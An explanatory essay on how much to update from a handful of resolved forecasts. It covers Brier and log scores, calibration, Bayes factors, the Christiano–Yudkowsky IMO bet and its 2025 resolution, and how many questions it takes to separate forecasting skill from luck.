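# How much a researcher should update from a small number of resolved forecasts

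## What does a resolved forecast give evidence about?

A forecast is a statement about an outcome that nobody yet knows. It resolves when the outcome becomes known and anyone can compare it with the number the forecaster gave. Weather services have graded forecasts this way for more than a century, and psychologists, economists and, more recently, AI researchers now do the same. Most of the theory concerns long series, such as a year of rain forecasts. A researcher more often has a handful of forecasts, their own or other people's, some of which have resolved, and must decide how much those results should change their mind, and about what.

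Suppose a forecaster gives a probability of 70% to each of five events, and three of them happen. Forecasts like these are usually graded with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). Each event that happened scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 and each that did not scores (0 − 0.7)² = 0.49, so the average is (3 × 0.09 + 2 × 0.49) / 5 = 0.25. A perfect score is 0. Someone who knew nothing and said 50% for every event would also have scored 0.25.

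Suppose a forecaster gives each of five events a 70% chance, and three of them happen. The forecaster's Brier score is 0.25, which looks bad because forecasting 50% every time would score the same. If one more event had happened, the score would have been 0.17, which looks respectable, though the forecaster would have done nothing differently. If the events were independent and each really had a 70% chance, exactly three would happen about 31% of the time, and exactly four about 36%.

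| Events that happen | Brier score for saying 70% | Probability if the true chance is 70% | Probability if the true chance is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.09 | 16.8% | 3.1% |
| 4 | 0.17 | 36.0% | 15.6% |
| 3 | 0.25 | 30.9% | 31.3% |
| 2 | 0.33 | 13.2% | 31.3% |
| 1 | 0.41 | 2.8% | 15.6% |
| 0 | 0.49 | 0.2% | 3.1% |

A forecaster who says 70% only when the true probability is 70% still fails to beat a constant forecast of 50% on about 47% of such sets, the sum of the lower four rows.

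### What forecasters state, and how it resolves

*Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) defines a probability forecast as a probability distribution over the possible outcomes of a future event. For a yes-or-no question, the distribution reduces to one number, like the 70% above. For a quantity, such as next year's best score on some test, the forecaster spreads probability over a range of values. If the forecaster put 41% on values lower than the actual result, the result is at the 41st percentile of the forecast.

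Resolution is the settling of the question, and it needs a rule that somebody wrote down beforehand. The rule can matter as much as the event. In 2023 a paper reported 84.3% on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, using OpenAI's GPT-4 with a tool for running code. Forecasters had a question open on that very test, and some asked whether the result counted. It did not, because the organisers had assumed contestants without calculators. (Statisticians also use "resolution" for something else, the degree to which a forecaster's numbers separate events that happen from events that don't. Here it always means the settling of a question.)

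### The two scores

The main alternative to the Brier score is the log score, which is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. With logarithms to base 2, every 50% forecast scores −1 and a correct forecast made with certainty scores 0, so closer to zero is better. The forecaster with three out of five averages −1.004, slightly worse than always saying 50%. With four out of five, the average is −0.76. Waghmare and Ziegel note that the public forecasting site Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score, while Metaculus, another such site, uses the log score.

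Both scores are "proper", which means that forecasters expect their best score when they say what they believe. Someone who believes 70% and says 70% expects a Brier score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, and saying either 90% or 50% instead worsens the expected score to 0.25. Some plausible scores lack this property. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) gives the example of paying a weather forecaster the probability she assigned to the weather that occurred. If she believes 70% sun, 20% cloud and 10% rain, she earns 0.54 on average by reporting those beliefs and 0.70 by claiming to be certain of sun. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a score that would not tempt forecasters to exaggerate, and wrote that a forecaster was "fooling nobody but himself" if he tried to beat the score by announcing unjustified certainties.

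The Brier and log scores differ in how they treat confident mistakes. If a forecaster gives 99% to something that fails to happen, the Brier penalty is 0.98, close to its maximum of 1. The log penalty is 6.6 times that of a 50% forecast, and it has no maximum. A forecaster who gives 0% to something that happens scores minus infinity, which no later forecast can offset. The log score also suits comparisons between rival views because, for unrelated events, the sum of the scores is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the whole set of results.

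Published Brier scores follow different conventions, so they aren't always directly comparable. Brier summed the squared difference between forecast and outcome over both "rain" and "no rain", so his scale runs from 0 to 2, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.5. Some research on forecasting tournaments still does this. Other writers put a minus sign in front so that higher is better.

### Calibration and skill

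Forecasters are well calibrated when the events they give 70% happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for their other probabilities. Dawid's *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982) describes calibration as a property of the "conceptually infinite" long run, which is a reason for caution when judging it from five results. Brier's paper has an early example of a poorly calibrated forecaster. In a series of 85 rain forecasts, it rained on only 40% of the occasions given between 60% and 79%, and on half of those given 80% or more. Rain was more frequent when the forecast probabilities were higher, but those probabilities were too high. The forecaster, or anyone reading the forecasts, could correct for that.

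Calibration alone does not make forecasts useful. Dawid gives the example of a forecaster who states the long-term frequency of rain every day. These forecasts are perfectly calibrated but don't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. In the running example, someone who said 60% for all five events would have matched the frequency exactly and scored 0.24. Someone who gave 90% to the three that happened and 20% to the two that didn't would have scored better, at 0.022. A good score requires both calibration and some ability to tell the events apart.

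Skill is the accuracy a forecaster would show over very many questions, rather than their score on a few. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023), in *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, define it as a tendency to perform consistently well relative to others, and they ask for many questions to reduce the effect of luck. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, points out that a forecaster who always says 50% gets a score of 0.25 whatever happens. Any other forecast may score better, but its score depends partly on luck, which is how the perfectly accurate forecaster in the example ties with the ignorant one. Simulations by Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, also show that the winner of a large tournament is less likely than intuition suggests to be among its best forecasters.

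A score also needs a baseline for comparison. Always forecasting 50% is the natural baseline when a researcher has no idea how often such events occur, but MacKay notes that where it rains one day in ten, always forecasting 10% already scores 0.09. A forecaster who scores 0.09 there has shown no skill beyond knowing the base rate, though the same score would be excellent on questions whose outcomes are evenly split.

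### The subject, the forecaster and oneself

A resolved forecast can give a researcher evidence about the subject (such as how fast it is changing), about the forecaster or method behind it, and, if the forecast was their own, about their own calibration. People tend to draw all of these conclusions at once. Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, did so in *AI forecasting two years in*, a 2023 review of forecasts of the best AI scores on two tests, MATH and MMLU (a collection of multiple-choice exams). The results fell at the 41st and 66th percentiles of his own distributions. He concluded that generalist forecasters with strong records were too pessimistic about AI progress, and he ranked five sources of forecasts, putting himself about level with the Metaculus crowd at the top. He also judged that he could make reasonable forecasts, "with the caveat of N=2".

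These conclusions rest on different evidence. Part of the ranking did not rest on outcomes. One tournament had asked only about 2024 and 2030, so Steinhardt compared its entrants' forecasts with what Metaculus users had since come to expect. For his own forecasts, he had better evidence than two percentiles because he had published his reasons. He had listed sources of improvement on MATH, and could check that most of them materialised. He could also see that he had forgotten an important one, since larger models also train on more data.

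The five events make the separation easier to see. Say that each is an AI system passing a set mark on some test by the end of the year, and that two views of the subject are in play. On the fast view each pass has a 70% chance, on the slow view 20%. Three passes out of five have a probability of 31% on the fast view and 5% on the slow one. The result is six times as probable if progress is fast, and so it is substantial evidence about the subject. (That ratio is a Bayes factor, the standard measure of how far a result should shift belief between two views.)

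The same result tells us almost nothing about the forecaster who said 70%. Someone who knew nothing would have got the same score. That doesn't show the forecaster is ignorant, though, since a perfect forecaster would get this score 31% of the time.

If a colleague had given 99% to each of the same five events, the three passes would be exactly as much evidence about the speed of AI progress as before, but they would also be strong evidence against the colleague's probabilities. If 99% had been right, three or fewer passes would come up about once in a thousand sets. The colleague's Brier score would be 0.39, far worse than always saying 50%. The colleague may well be right that progress is fast, but these results give no reason to trust the probabilities they assign.

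The same distinction arises in international politics. According to *Tracking Forecasting Accuracy of Geopolitical Schools of Thought* (2024), a theorist's forecasting record gives little evidence about whether the theory is true, but considerable evidence about how far to believe that theorist on the likely results of a policy. A general theory holds other things equal, and in a real crisis they never are, so each forecast also depends on the theorist's judgment of the particular case. A miss could come from either the theory or that judgment. The calculation with fast and slow progress avoids this problem only because the probabilities under both views were fixed in advance, which seldom happens with real schools of thought. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) propose that rival schools negotiate such bets with one another before the outcome, so that the results can also count for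 or against the theories.

Resolved forecasts also give evidence about the researcher's own calibration. Suppose the researcher made the forecasts and wonders whether events they call 70% likely happen 70% of the time or only half the time. As the table shows, the probability that exactly three out of five happen is 30.9% in the first case and 31.3% in the second, so that result is almost no evidence either way. Four out of five would have favoured 70% by a little over two to one, which is only weak evidence.

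Resolved forecasts can teach a researcher about their own calibration only if the researcher first allows that they might be miscalibrated. Dawid proved that a forecaster who updates daily and whose probabilities all follow from one consistent set of beliefs must be certain of being well calibrated in the long run. Such a forecaster could see 80% of daily temperatures land above the level they had given a 50% chance of being exceeded, and still attribute it all to chance. Dawid considered this a problem for the theory, because no realistic forecaster is that sure of their own calibration. Before looking at the results, a researcher should therefore give some weight to the possibility that events they call 70% likely happen 50% or 85% of the time.

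Learning from resolved forecasts requires a written record of the predictions. Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI forecasting, reviewed her 2025 forecasts on the blog Planned Obsolescence and found that she had been somewhat too optimistic about AI test scores and much too pessimistic about AI companies' revenue. She had the impression that she had made the opposite errors in earlier years, but she could not confirm it because she had not registered clear predictions then.

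### Few results, often related, with the answers already known

Cotra's forecasts come from a survey that the AI Digest, a site that explains AI developments, opened in late 2024. The set is fairly typical of what a researcher has to work with. In the survey, 421 people answered eleven questions about the end of 2025. Ten of the questions resolved. The eleventh, on whether OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk from AI persuasion, did not resolve because OpenAI dropped that category in April 2025. After the forecasts were scored, the best result on OSWorld, a test of simple computer use, rose from 66.3% to 72.6%. The median forecast had been 60%.

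The ten forecasts were also not separate pieces of evidence. Five were about scores on AI tests, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* notes that these scores are quite correlated, perhaps because one underlying capability drives them all. If a single strong model raises every score, a forecaster who underestimated it will be too low on several questions for the same reason. The calculations above, which treated the five events as unrelated, would then overstate how much the results show about the speed of progress.

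Whoever reviews a forecast also knows how things turned out. In January 2026, Cotra made a new set of forecasts, including that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. Months later, amid frequent news of AI proving theorems, she decided that this forecast had clearly failed. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) records that when she checked, the case was more ambiguous than she had assumed. She then reviewed all ten of her qualitative forecasts, five months early. This is much better than rescoring only the one in the news, but an apparent miss still determined when she did the review.

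## How far should one resolved forecast shift belief between two rival views?

Three passes out of five were about six times as probable on the fast view of AI progress as on the slow one. That ratio doesn't tell a researcher what to believe, because it leaves out how plausible each view was beforehand. Bayes' theorem supplies the rest. The probability of a view after an outcome equals its probability before, times the probability the view gave to the outcome, divided by the overall probability of the outcome. If we write this down for two views and divide one line by the other, the overall probability cancels:

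odds after = odds before × (probability on view A ÷ probability on view B)

The term in brackets is the Bayes factor. Someone who had put 25% on the fast view (odds of 1 to 3) should move to 67% (odds of 2 to 1). Someone who had put 1% on it should move to about 6%. The two still disagree, but both have updated correctly on the evidence.

The Bayes factor in bits is the difference between the two views' base-2 log scores, because the logarithm of a ratio is the difference between two logarithms. The difference between their Brier scores does not determine the Bayes factor. For example, if one view gives an event a 1% probability, the other gives it 2%, and the event happens, the evidence favours the second view by 2 to 1, but their Brier scores are nearly equal, at 0.98 and 0.96.

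### Christiano's 8% and Yudkowsky's 16%

In November 2021 the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky were arguing about whether AI progress would be mostly smooth, as Christiano thought, or prone to sudden jumps. They looked for a question on which their forecasts differed and chose the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for high-school students. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) put 8% on an AI winning gold at one of the contests from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky had said at least 16%, which Christiano later treated as exactly 16%.

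If an AI won gold, the result would favour Yudkowsky by a factor of 0.16 / 0.08 = 2, which is one bit. If none did, it would favour Christiano by a factor of 0.92 / 0.84 = 1.095, or 0.13 bits, which he rounded to an eighth of a bit.

These amounts balance, even though they look unfair to Christiano. An observer who gives the two men equal weight puts the probability of a gold at 12%, the average of 8% and 16%. A gold would raise the weight on Yudkowsky's number from 50% to 66.7%, and no gold would lower it to 47.7%. The expected rise is 12% of 16.7 points and the expected fall is 88% of 2.3 points, and both come to 2 points. This is an example of conservation of expected evidence, the rule that a person's current belief must equal the average of the beliefs they might hold after the outcome, weighted by how probable each outcome is. Anyone who would count a gold as evidence for Yudkowsky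 must therefore count the lack of one as evidence for Christiano, though much weaker.

Christiano had relied on the same principle in his 2021 conversation with Yudkowsky, when Yudkowsky cited a surprising result in game-playing AI as evidence against his view. Christiano replied that "you just can't win that much by citing isolated events" to which he would have given 10%. A rival gains from such an event only by giving it more than 10%, which leaves less than 90% for the ordinary outcomes. Suppose Christiano gives 8% and Yudkowsky 16% on each of a hundred unrelated questions, and eight of the events happen. Yudkowsky gains 8 bits on those eight, but Christiano gains about 12 on the other ninety-two and finishes about 4 bits ahead. Someone who remembered only the surprises would think Yudkowsky had won easily, but he comes out ahead only if more than about 11.6% of the events happen.

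When the event happens, the update depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities. A forecaster who said 16% against a rival's 8% gains a factor of 2, the same as one who said two thirds against one third. Christiano thought Yudkowsky would probably want to claim more credit than that, and urged him to state a higher number in advance if so. One commenter on the post committed to 30%, which would gain a factor of 3.75 against Christiano's 8% after a gold and lose a factor of 1.31 otherwise.

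### What Christiano said he would conclude

Christiano also stated in the post how he would update after a gold. He would raise his probability of transformative AI (AI powerful enough to remake the economy) by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%, and his probability of a "hard takeoff", an abrupt jump to very powerful AI, from 30% to perhaps 50%. Yudkowsky would get "1 bit of epistemic credit", and Christiano would take the result as some evidence that his own error bars were too narrow.

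By the same rule, going from 25% to 40% doubles the odds, from 1:3 to 2:3, so he was implying that a gold was twice as probable if transformative AI would arrive by 2040 as if it would not. The takeoff figures imply a factor of 2.3. He didn't say what he would conclude if no AI won, but conservation of expected evidence determines those figures. Given an 8% chance of rising to 40%, his 25% has to fall to 23.7% otherwise, and the 30% to 28.3%. Four years without a gold should have made him slightly more confident that powerful AI was far off.

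He called the bet mostly a test of one intuition about a field he had never worked in. He said it bore little on whether trends can be extrapolated, since theorem proving had almost no trend, or on whether progress is smooth in crowded fields, since few people had worked on theorem proving. These questions were closer to what the two men disagreed about, but they couldn't find a bet on them.

### Should the factor be 2 or 1.05?

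Christiano originally wrote that an observer who had weighted the two men equally should give Yudkowsky twice Christiano's weight after a gold, and otherwise give Christiano 1.1 times Yudkowsky's. A commenter objected that this was far too strong, given how little effort either man had spent on the question, and proposed ratios of about 1.05 and 1.005. Christiano replied that his numbers were right for a mixture of experts, in which each forecaster's weight is multiplied by the probability they gave to what happened. He agreed that the numbers were unreasonable as advice and moved them to a footnote.

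Another commenter had checked the arithmetic by treating the weights as money. Each man starts with 1,000 units of play money and they bet against each other. At a price of 12%, Christiano would stake 333 and Yudkowsky 45. After a gold they hold 667 and 1,333, which is 2 to 1, and otherwise 1,045 and 955, which is 1.095 to 1. (The commenter used odds of 9 to 1 and so got 1.08 for the second ratio.)

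The commenter's 1.05 is about 2 to the power 0.07. An observer who discounts this way counts the result as about 7% of a result, so Yudkowsky would need fourteen such wins to earn the credit that the plain rule gives him for one. The same power turns 1.095 into 1.006, close to the proposed 1.005. The two discounts are therefore roughly consistent, but whether such a steep discount is justified depends on the reasons for it.

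Christiano mentioned that neither man had thought very carefully about his number. Loosely held numbers call for a discount only if they make the two men look further apart than they are. If another hour's thought was equally likely to move Christiano to 4% or to 12%, he should still say 8% now, and the factor doesn't change. But there is some evidence that the numbers did exaggerate the disagreement. Christiano had said less than 4% early in the conversation, which would have given a factor above 4, and raised it within the week after looking at past problems and medal thresholds. He later blamed a tendency to overestimate how hard tasks in one's own field are for machines, and also "adverse selection", because Yudkowsky had picked the claim he most disagreed with. A rival who searches someone's opinions for the one that seems most wrong will tend to find a number that is extreme partly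 by chance.

His other reason was that the bet compared a few hours of thinking by each man, while observers want to know whose model of AI is right. Suppose that only part of the gap between 8% and 16% comes from the two theories, and that the rest is accident. Then the theories themselves imply probabilities closer to the 12% in the middle:

| Share of the gap due to the theories | Implied probabilities of gold | Factor if gold | Factor if no gold |
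|---|---|---|---|
| All | 8% and 16% | 2.00 | 1.095 |
| Half | 10% and 14% | 1.40 | 1.047 |
| A quarter | 11% and 13% | 1.18 | 1.023 |
| 7% | 11.7% and 12.3% | 1.05 | 1.006 |

The power and the share are almost equal, so the discount can be read as the share. Someone who chooses a factor of 1.05 believes that the two theories differ by about half a percentage point on this question. That is defensible for the dispute over smooth or sudden progress, since Christiano himself said the bet had little bearing on it. But the discount is too steep for the narrower question of who had the better sense of how quickly AI would learn mathematics. That question is about the stated numbers themselves, so a factor near 2 seems right.

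People also discount because both views might be wrong, which is a reason for care but not for changing the factor. If we add the commenter's 30% as a third view and give each view a third of the weight, a gold changes the weights to 15% for Christiano's number, 30% for Yudkowsky's and 56% for the commenter's. Yudkowsky's weight is still twice Christiano's, as it was without the third view, but it has fallen from a third to 30%. The factor only compares two views, so it can favour one that the same result makes less credible.

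Christiano also pointed out that the bet was not independent of what else people knew about the two men. An observer who had already moved toward Yudkowsky because of other AI surprises would count some of the same evidence twice by updating on the bet as well.

The commenter who proposed 1.05 also wanted a finer-grained question, and would have updated more on a gold in 2022 than on one in 2025. A yes-or-no question covering four contests doesn't distinguish between those outcomes.

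### The 2025 Olympiad

On 19 July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental language model had solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, scoring 35 out of 42, the minimum for gold. According to the announcement, reproduced in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* (2025), the model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours without tools or internet access, and three former medallists graded its proofs. Google DeepMind announced the same score two days later, and the contest's coordinators officially graded its model's proofs.

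It was still not obvious that Yudkowsky had won, because the two men had worded their forecasts differently. Christiano, following a published challenge, meant an AI built before the contest that could win gold under its time limits. The challenge also required the AI to be open source. Yudkowsky had rejected that condition as an irrelevant obstacle and said he would stand by 16% for "the technical capability existing by end of 2025". Traders on Manifold, a play-money betting site, argued over the difference in the comments on the bet's market. Some thought a later system could qualify by solving an old contest's problems, provided it had never seen them. Christiano answered that he would judge only by the 2025 contest.

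Shortly before the 2025 Olympiad began, Christiano posted terms on the page for the market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. The developers had to finalize the system before seeing the problems, and could not run a hundred attempts and report the best. Problems would earn no partial credit. He would accept a company's own grading if it looked defensible. He would have given 10% to a version that allowed attempts on the 2025 problems until the end of the year, and at that probability the factor after a gold is 1.6, or 0.68 bits. Christiano wrote that if Yudkowsky claimed victory on that basis, the two "just weren't predicting the same event".

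One commenter on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* thought OpenAI's result did not yet meet the terms but came close, and another thought it satisfied Yudkowsky's wording. The market later resolved yes, with Christiano's confirmation.

Christiano had also put 4% on an AI solving the "hardest problem" at any of the contests, but none did. In 2025 the hardest was problem 6, which neither company's model solved. In 2024 it was problem 3, because Christiano's definition switched from problem 6 to problem 3 whenever problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics. Google's AlphaProof, which writes proofs in a formal language, failed problem 3 that year, though it solved problem 6 after days of computation. Yudkowsky never gave a number for this question, so the result can't shift the odds between them. It does affect how far Christiano should move, since he had said in advance that a gold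 without the hardest problem would change his mind in the same direction as solving it would, but by less.

### When the news arrives before the resolution

*We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, argues that the gold medals themselves taught very little. It relies on difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team, on a scale from 5 to 50. The five problems that the models solved were rated between 5 and 25, and the sixth was rated 50, harder than anything an AI had solved. The contest therefore placed AI's ability between 25 and 50, which people who followed the field already knew. In May, Google had announced that a version of its Gemini model had solved a US olympiad problem rated 30. Epoch AI did see some progress in reliability, because the models had produced five complete proofs with a single submission each.

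Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* (2025), published before the contest, gave only a 5% chance that a language model would solve problem 3 or problem 6, or find a qualitatively creative proof. Solving five of the six problems, as happened, requires solving at least one of those two, so the forecast gave that result at most a 5% chance. Epoch AI explains the miss by saying that problem 3 was unusually easy. Chen had rated five problems at 25 or below in only one other contest since 2000. This is a better excuse than most, because the ratings measure difficulty for humans and don't depend on how the AI systems did. Epoch AI had also warned beforehand that a gold from AlphaProof "might tell us nothing" if the problems suited it. Still, a rival who had given a language model a 20% chance of solving one of those two problems would have gained a factor of 4 over Epoch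 AI on the forecast as written. An easy exam makes the result weak evidence about AI's abilities, but the forecaster's record should still include the miss.

The two accounts of July 2025 measure the update over different periods. The factor of 2 comes from comparing probabilities that the two men stated in 2021 and 2022, so it covers everything that happened between then and the resolution. Epoch AI asked what the contest added to what was known the week before. Much of the news had come out by then, including AlphaProof's silver-level result in 2024. Before the 2025 contest, Christiano had written that public progress in mathematics over the previous four years had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected.

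A researcher can update at each instalment rather than waiting. Start again from equal weights, and assume that news bears on the two men's numbers only by making a gold more or less probable. The weight on Yudkowsky's number is then the chance of a gold times 66.7%, plus the chance of no gold times 47.7%. With the prices on Manifold as the chance of a gold, it moved like this:

| Date | Probability of gold | Weight on Yudkowsky's number |
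|---|---|---|
| At the start | 12% (average of the two men) | 50.0% |
| May 2025 | 82% | 63.3% |
| Shortly before the July 2025 contest | 45% | 56.3% |
| After OpenAI's announcement | 93% | 65.3% |
| After the market resolved yes | 100% | 66.7% |

The May price comes from an earlier copy of the market page. To someone who believed it, the gold was worth little more than 3 of the 16.7 points. To someone who believed the July price, it was worth more than 10. Commenters under *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* argued about how surprising the result was. One wrote that the headline was no update for anyone paying attention, and another pointed out that the market had stood at about 40%. The second had better evidence, and one OpenAI researcher wrote, in a statement that Willison (2025) reposted, that the result surprised many people inside the company.

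A researcher who updated along the way and one who ignored the subject until resolution should both end at 66.7%. Someone who had already reached 63.3% in May and then applied the full factor of 2 in July would be counting the same evidence twice, and would wrongly end at 77.5%.

### When nobody stated the probabilities in advance

Christiano and Yudkowsky each gave a probability, so their Bayes factor is the ratio of the probabilities they gave to what happened. Often a researcher has only a vague view, such as "prediction markets are good at this", that gives the results no definite probability. The researcher must then choose how to turn the view into probabilities, and with very few results that choice can decide the answer.

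*0.836 Bits of Evidence In Favor of Futarchy* (niplav and Claude+, 2024) estimates how far the accuracy of two prediction markets should raise belief in futarchy, the use of prediction markets to choose actions. niplav, a pseudonymous blogger, had set up the markets on two self-experiments, one on the Pomodoro method of timed work and one on vitamin D. The markets' log scores were −0.326 and −0.333, in natural logarithms, where always forecasting 50% scores −0.69. niplav rejected an exponential prior, partly because it made the typical market worse than chance, and dropped a gamma prior after not getting "the pretty results I wanted". The final model assumes that the gap between a market's score and a perfect score follows a half-normal distribution, the right-hand half of a bell curve, whose width measures how inaccurate markets usually are. A fit to the two scores gave a width of 0.434.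 The scores were 1.8 times as probable under this width as under the width of 0.7 used for the sceptical view, which amounts to 0.868 bits of evidence. The title gives 0.836, and an earlier title gave 0.202.

The post acknowledges in footnotes that its search for a prior was "very bad statistical practice" and that its assumptions were cherry-picked. The larger problem is that the width of 0.434 came from the same two scores it was then used to explain, so the comparison favours a prediction that nobody had made beforehand. Before the experiments, the favourable view allowed a range of widths, some of which fit the scores badly, and the Bayes factor should average over all of them. Averaging over the post's own prior for the width, a half-normal with scale 0.5, gives a factor of 1.03, or 0.05 bits, in place of 0.868. No other scale takes the factor above 1.04, and a scale of 1, which allows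 for much less accurate markets, gives 1.2 to 1 against futarchy.

A simpler comparison needs no such prior. Log scores of −0.326 and −0.333 each correspond to giving about 72% to what happened. If each market counts as one question, the prices made the two results 2.07 times as probable as a constant 50% did, which is just over one bit of evidence. This factor uses only probabilities that existed before the results, but it only compares prices in two markets with a constant 50%. A sceptic about futarchy could accept it without expecting the next market to do as well.

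## How many resolved forecasts does it take to tell skill from luck?

Researchers more often want to know which of two forecasters to trust on the next question than whether one of them can beat a constant 50%. A few scores are a poor guide to which one to trust, because luck affects each score much more than skill does.

Suppose two forecasters give an event the probabilities a and b, and its true probability is p. Let X be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The difference between their Brier scores is

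(X − a)² − (X − b)² = (a − b)(a + b − 2X)

On average X equals p, so the average difference is (a − b)(a + b − 2p). This equals (a − p)² − (b − p)², the difference between the two forecasters' squared errors relative to p. The only random part of the difference is −2(a − b)X. X has variance p(1 − p), so the difference has variance 4(a − b)²p(1 − p).

If events have a true probability of 70%, a forecaster who says 70% gains an average of 0.1² = 0.01 per question over a rival who says 60%, but the standard deviation of the gain is 2 × 0.1 × √0.21 = 0.092, about nine times as large. Over n unrelated questions, the expected average gain is still 0.01, while the standard deviation of that average (the standard error) falls to 0.092/√n. The last column of the table gives the number of questions at which the expected lead reaches two standard errors, which puts the better forecaster ahead about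 98% of the time.

| Rival's forecast | Average lead per question | Standard deviation per question | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.01 | 0.092 | 336 |
| 50% | 0.04 | 0.183 | 84 |
| 40% | 0.09 | 0.275 | 37 |

When one forecaster is exactly right, telling the two apart takes 16p(1 − p)/(a − b)² questions, where p is the true probability and a and b are the forecasts. Halving the gap between the forecasts quadruples that number, so it takes about 1,340 questions to tell a forecaster who correctly says 70% from one who says 65%. With the running example's five events, the forecaster who says 70% beats the one who says 60% only if at least four happen, which has a 53% chance. With ten events, at least seven must happen, which has a 65% chance.

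These counts assume that both people answer the same questions, so much of the luck is common to both and cancels. If they answered separate sets of similar questions, each would need about 1,680 instead of 336. The counts also assume that the questions are unrelated. Fifty state forecasts for one US election tend to miss in the same direction, so they carry much less information than fifty forecasts on unrelated questions.

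In practice nobody knows p, so MacKay uses the fact that 4p(1 − p) is never more than 1. If two forecasters' probabilities typically differ by δ, the standard error of the gap between their average scores is therefore at most δ/√n. For a typical difference of 0.1 and 100 questions, that is 0.01, and he suggests treating a lead of more than 0.02 as a sign of a real difference. Luck alone seldom produces a lead that large, but the rule misses most real differences of this size. A perfect forecaster expects to lead a rival who is always 10 percentage points off by only 0.01, and would pass the 0.02 mark about 16% of the time. MacKay calculates that the rival would finish ahead about 16% of the time over 100 questions and 2% over 400.

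MacKay applied the rule to a contest he had won. His mathematics department at York ran a tournament on the 64 matches of the 2010 football World Cup, and he beat the runner-up, who had copied bookmakers' odds, by 0.002. He concluded that he had probably got lucky, and that he could rank the top 15 to 20 entrants only to within three to five places.

### Why the best forecaster may not win

A tournament adds another difficulty, because the winner is the person with the best score out of many. Aldous simulated tournaments of 100 questions, ten at each true probability of 5%, 15%, 25% and so on up to 95%. On a question with true probability p, a contestant with typical error σ forecasts either p + σ or p − σ at random, kept between 0 and 1.

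He began with contests between two people. The table shows how often the more accurate one got the better score.

| Error of the more accurate forecaster | Rival's error 5 points larger | 10 points larger | 15 points larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 87% | 95% |
| 5 points | 77% | 92% | 97% |
| 10 points | 78% | 92% | 97% |
| 15 points | 76% | 92% | 97% |
| 20 points | 76% | 91% | |
| 25 points | 73% | | |

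The variance formula gives almost the same figures. A perfect forecaster beats a rival with a 5-point error by an average of 0.0025 per question, and the standard error over 100 questions is 0.0041, so the perfect forecaster has a 73% chance of winning.

Aldous then entered 300 contestants, with errors spread evenly from 0 to 30 points. The most likely winner ranked around 100th in accuracy, and the most accurate contestants never won. He explains this paradox by noting that the best few contestants make nearly identical forecasts and so get nearly identical scores, as if they were one person. Contestants with errors of about 10 points score worse on average, but their forecasts differ more from one another, and some can win because most of their errors happen to fall on the side of what actually occurred.

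A short calculation shows why the winner ranks around 100th in skill. Over 100 questions, a contestant with error σ expects to finish 100σ² points behind a perfect forecaster, with a standard deviation of about 8.2σ. The luckiest of a hundred people does, on average, about 2.5 standard deviations better than expected. With that much luck, the contestant finishes 20.5σ − 100σ² points ahead of the perfect forecaster, a lead that is largest when σ is about 0.10. In a field of 300 with errors spread evenly from 0 to 0.3, someone with an error of 0.10 ranks about 100th.

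The result depends on the best contestants being almost perfect. When Aldous raised the range of errors to 5–35 points, then 10–40 and 15–45, the better forecasters soon became more likely to win, though winners were still less concentrated among the very best than he thought people would guess. The top ten scorers followed a similar pattern. Drawing each error at random from a range, instead of always adding or subtracting σ, made the effect stronger. In another version, half the contestants always guessed too high and half too low. Near-perfect contestants then tended to win when events happened about as often as their probabilities implied, but a biased contestant could win by luck when events happened more or less often than that.

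Aldous concedes that his main model unrealistically assumes that contestants have no general tendency to forecast too high or too low and, more seriously, that their errors are independent. Real forecasters read much the same news and tend to be wrong in the same direction, so 300 of them don't make 300 unrelated sets of errors. That should reduce the advantage of the merely lucky, though he did not simulate it. He concludes that winning is strong evidence of superior ability only when even the better forecasters are not reliably close to the true probabilities. That condition probably holds in geopolitics, but it is hard to check because nobody sees the true probabilities.

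### Shrinkage

Any score that someone picks out because it is extreme will probably overstate the skill behind it. Shrinkage corrects for this. It starts from the average of comparable forecasters and moves only part of the way toward the observed score. The best fraction to move is

weight = skill variance / (skill variance + noise variance / n)

where the skill variance measures how much forecasters' long-run scores really differ, the noise variance measures the luck in one question, and n is the number of questions.

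Suppose long-run Brier scores have a standard deviation of 0.02 across forecasters, and luck on one question, relative to the average forecaster, has a standard deviation of 0.1. By MacKay's bound, 0.1 is the largest possible value for someone whose forecasts typically differ from the average by 10 points. The weight then simplifies to n / (n + 25). Suppose also that a forecaster's average score is 0.03 better than the average forecaster's. The table shows how much of that lead to believe and, if skill and luck both follow bell curves, the probability that the forecaster really is better than average.

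| Questions | Weight | Best estimate of the true lead | Chance of being better than average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.17 | 0.005 | 61% |
| 20 | 0.44 | 0.013 | 81% |
| 100 | 0.80 | 0.024 | 99.6% |

The weight is 0.07 for two questions, which gives an idea of how much Steinhardt's caveat of "N=2" should count. For ten questions, as in the AI Digest survey, it is 0.29. If those ten questions had been unrelated and these figures applied, the top scorer among the 421 entrants would most likely have been around the 94th percentile in skill, with about twenty people more skilled.

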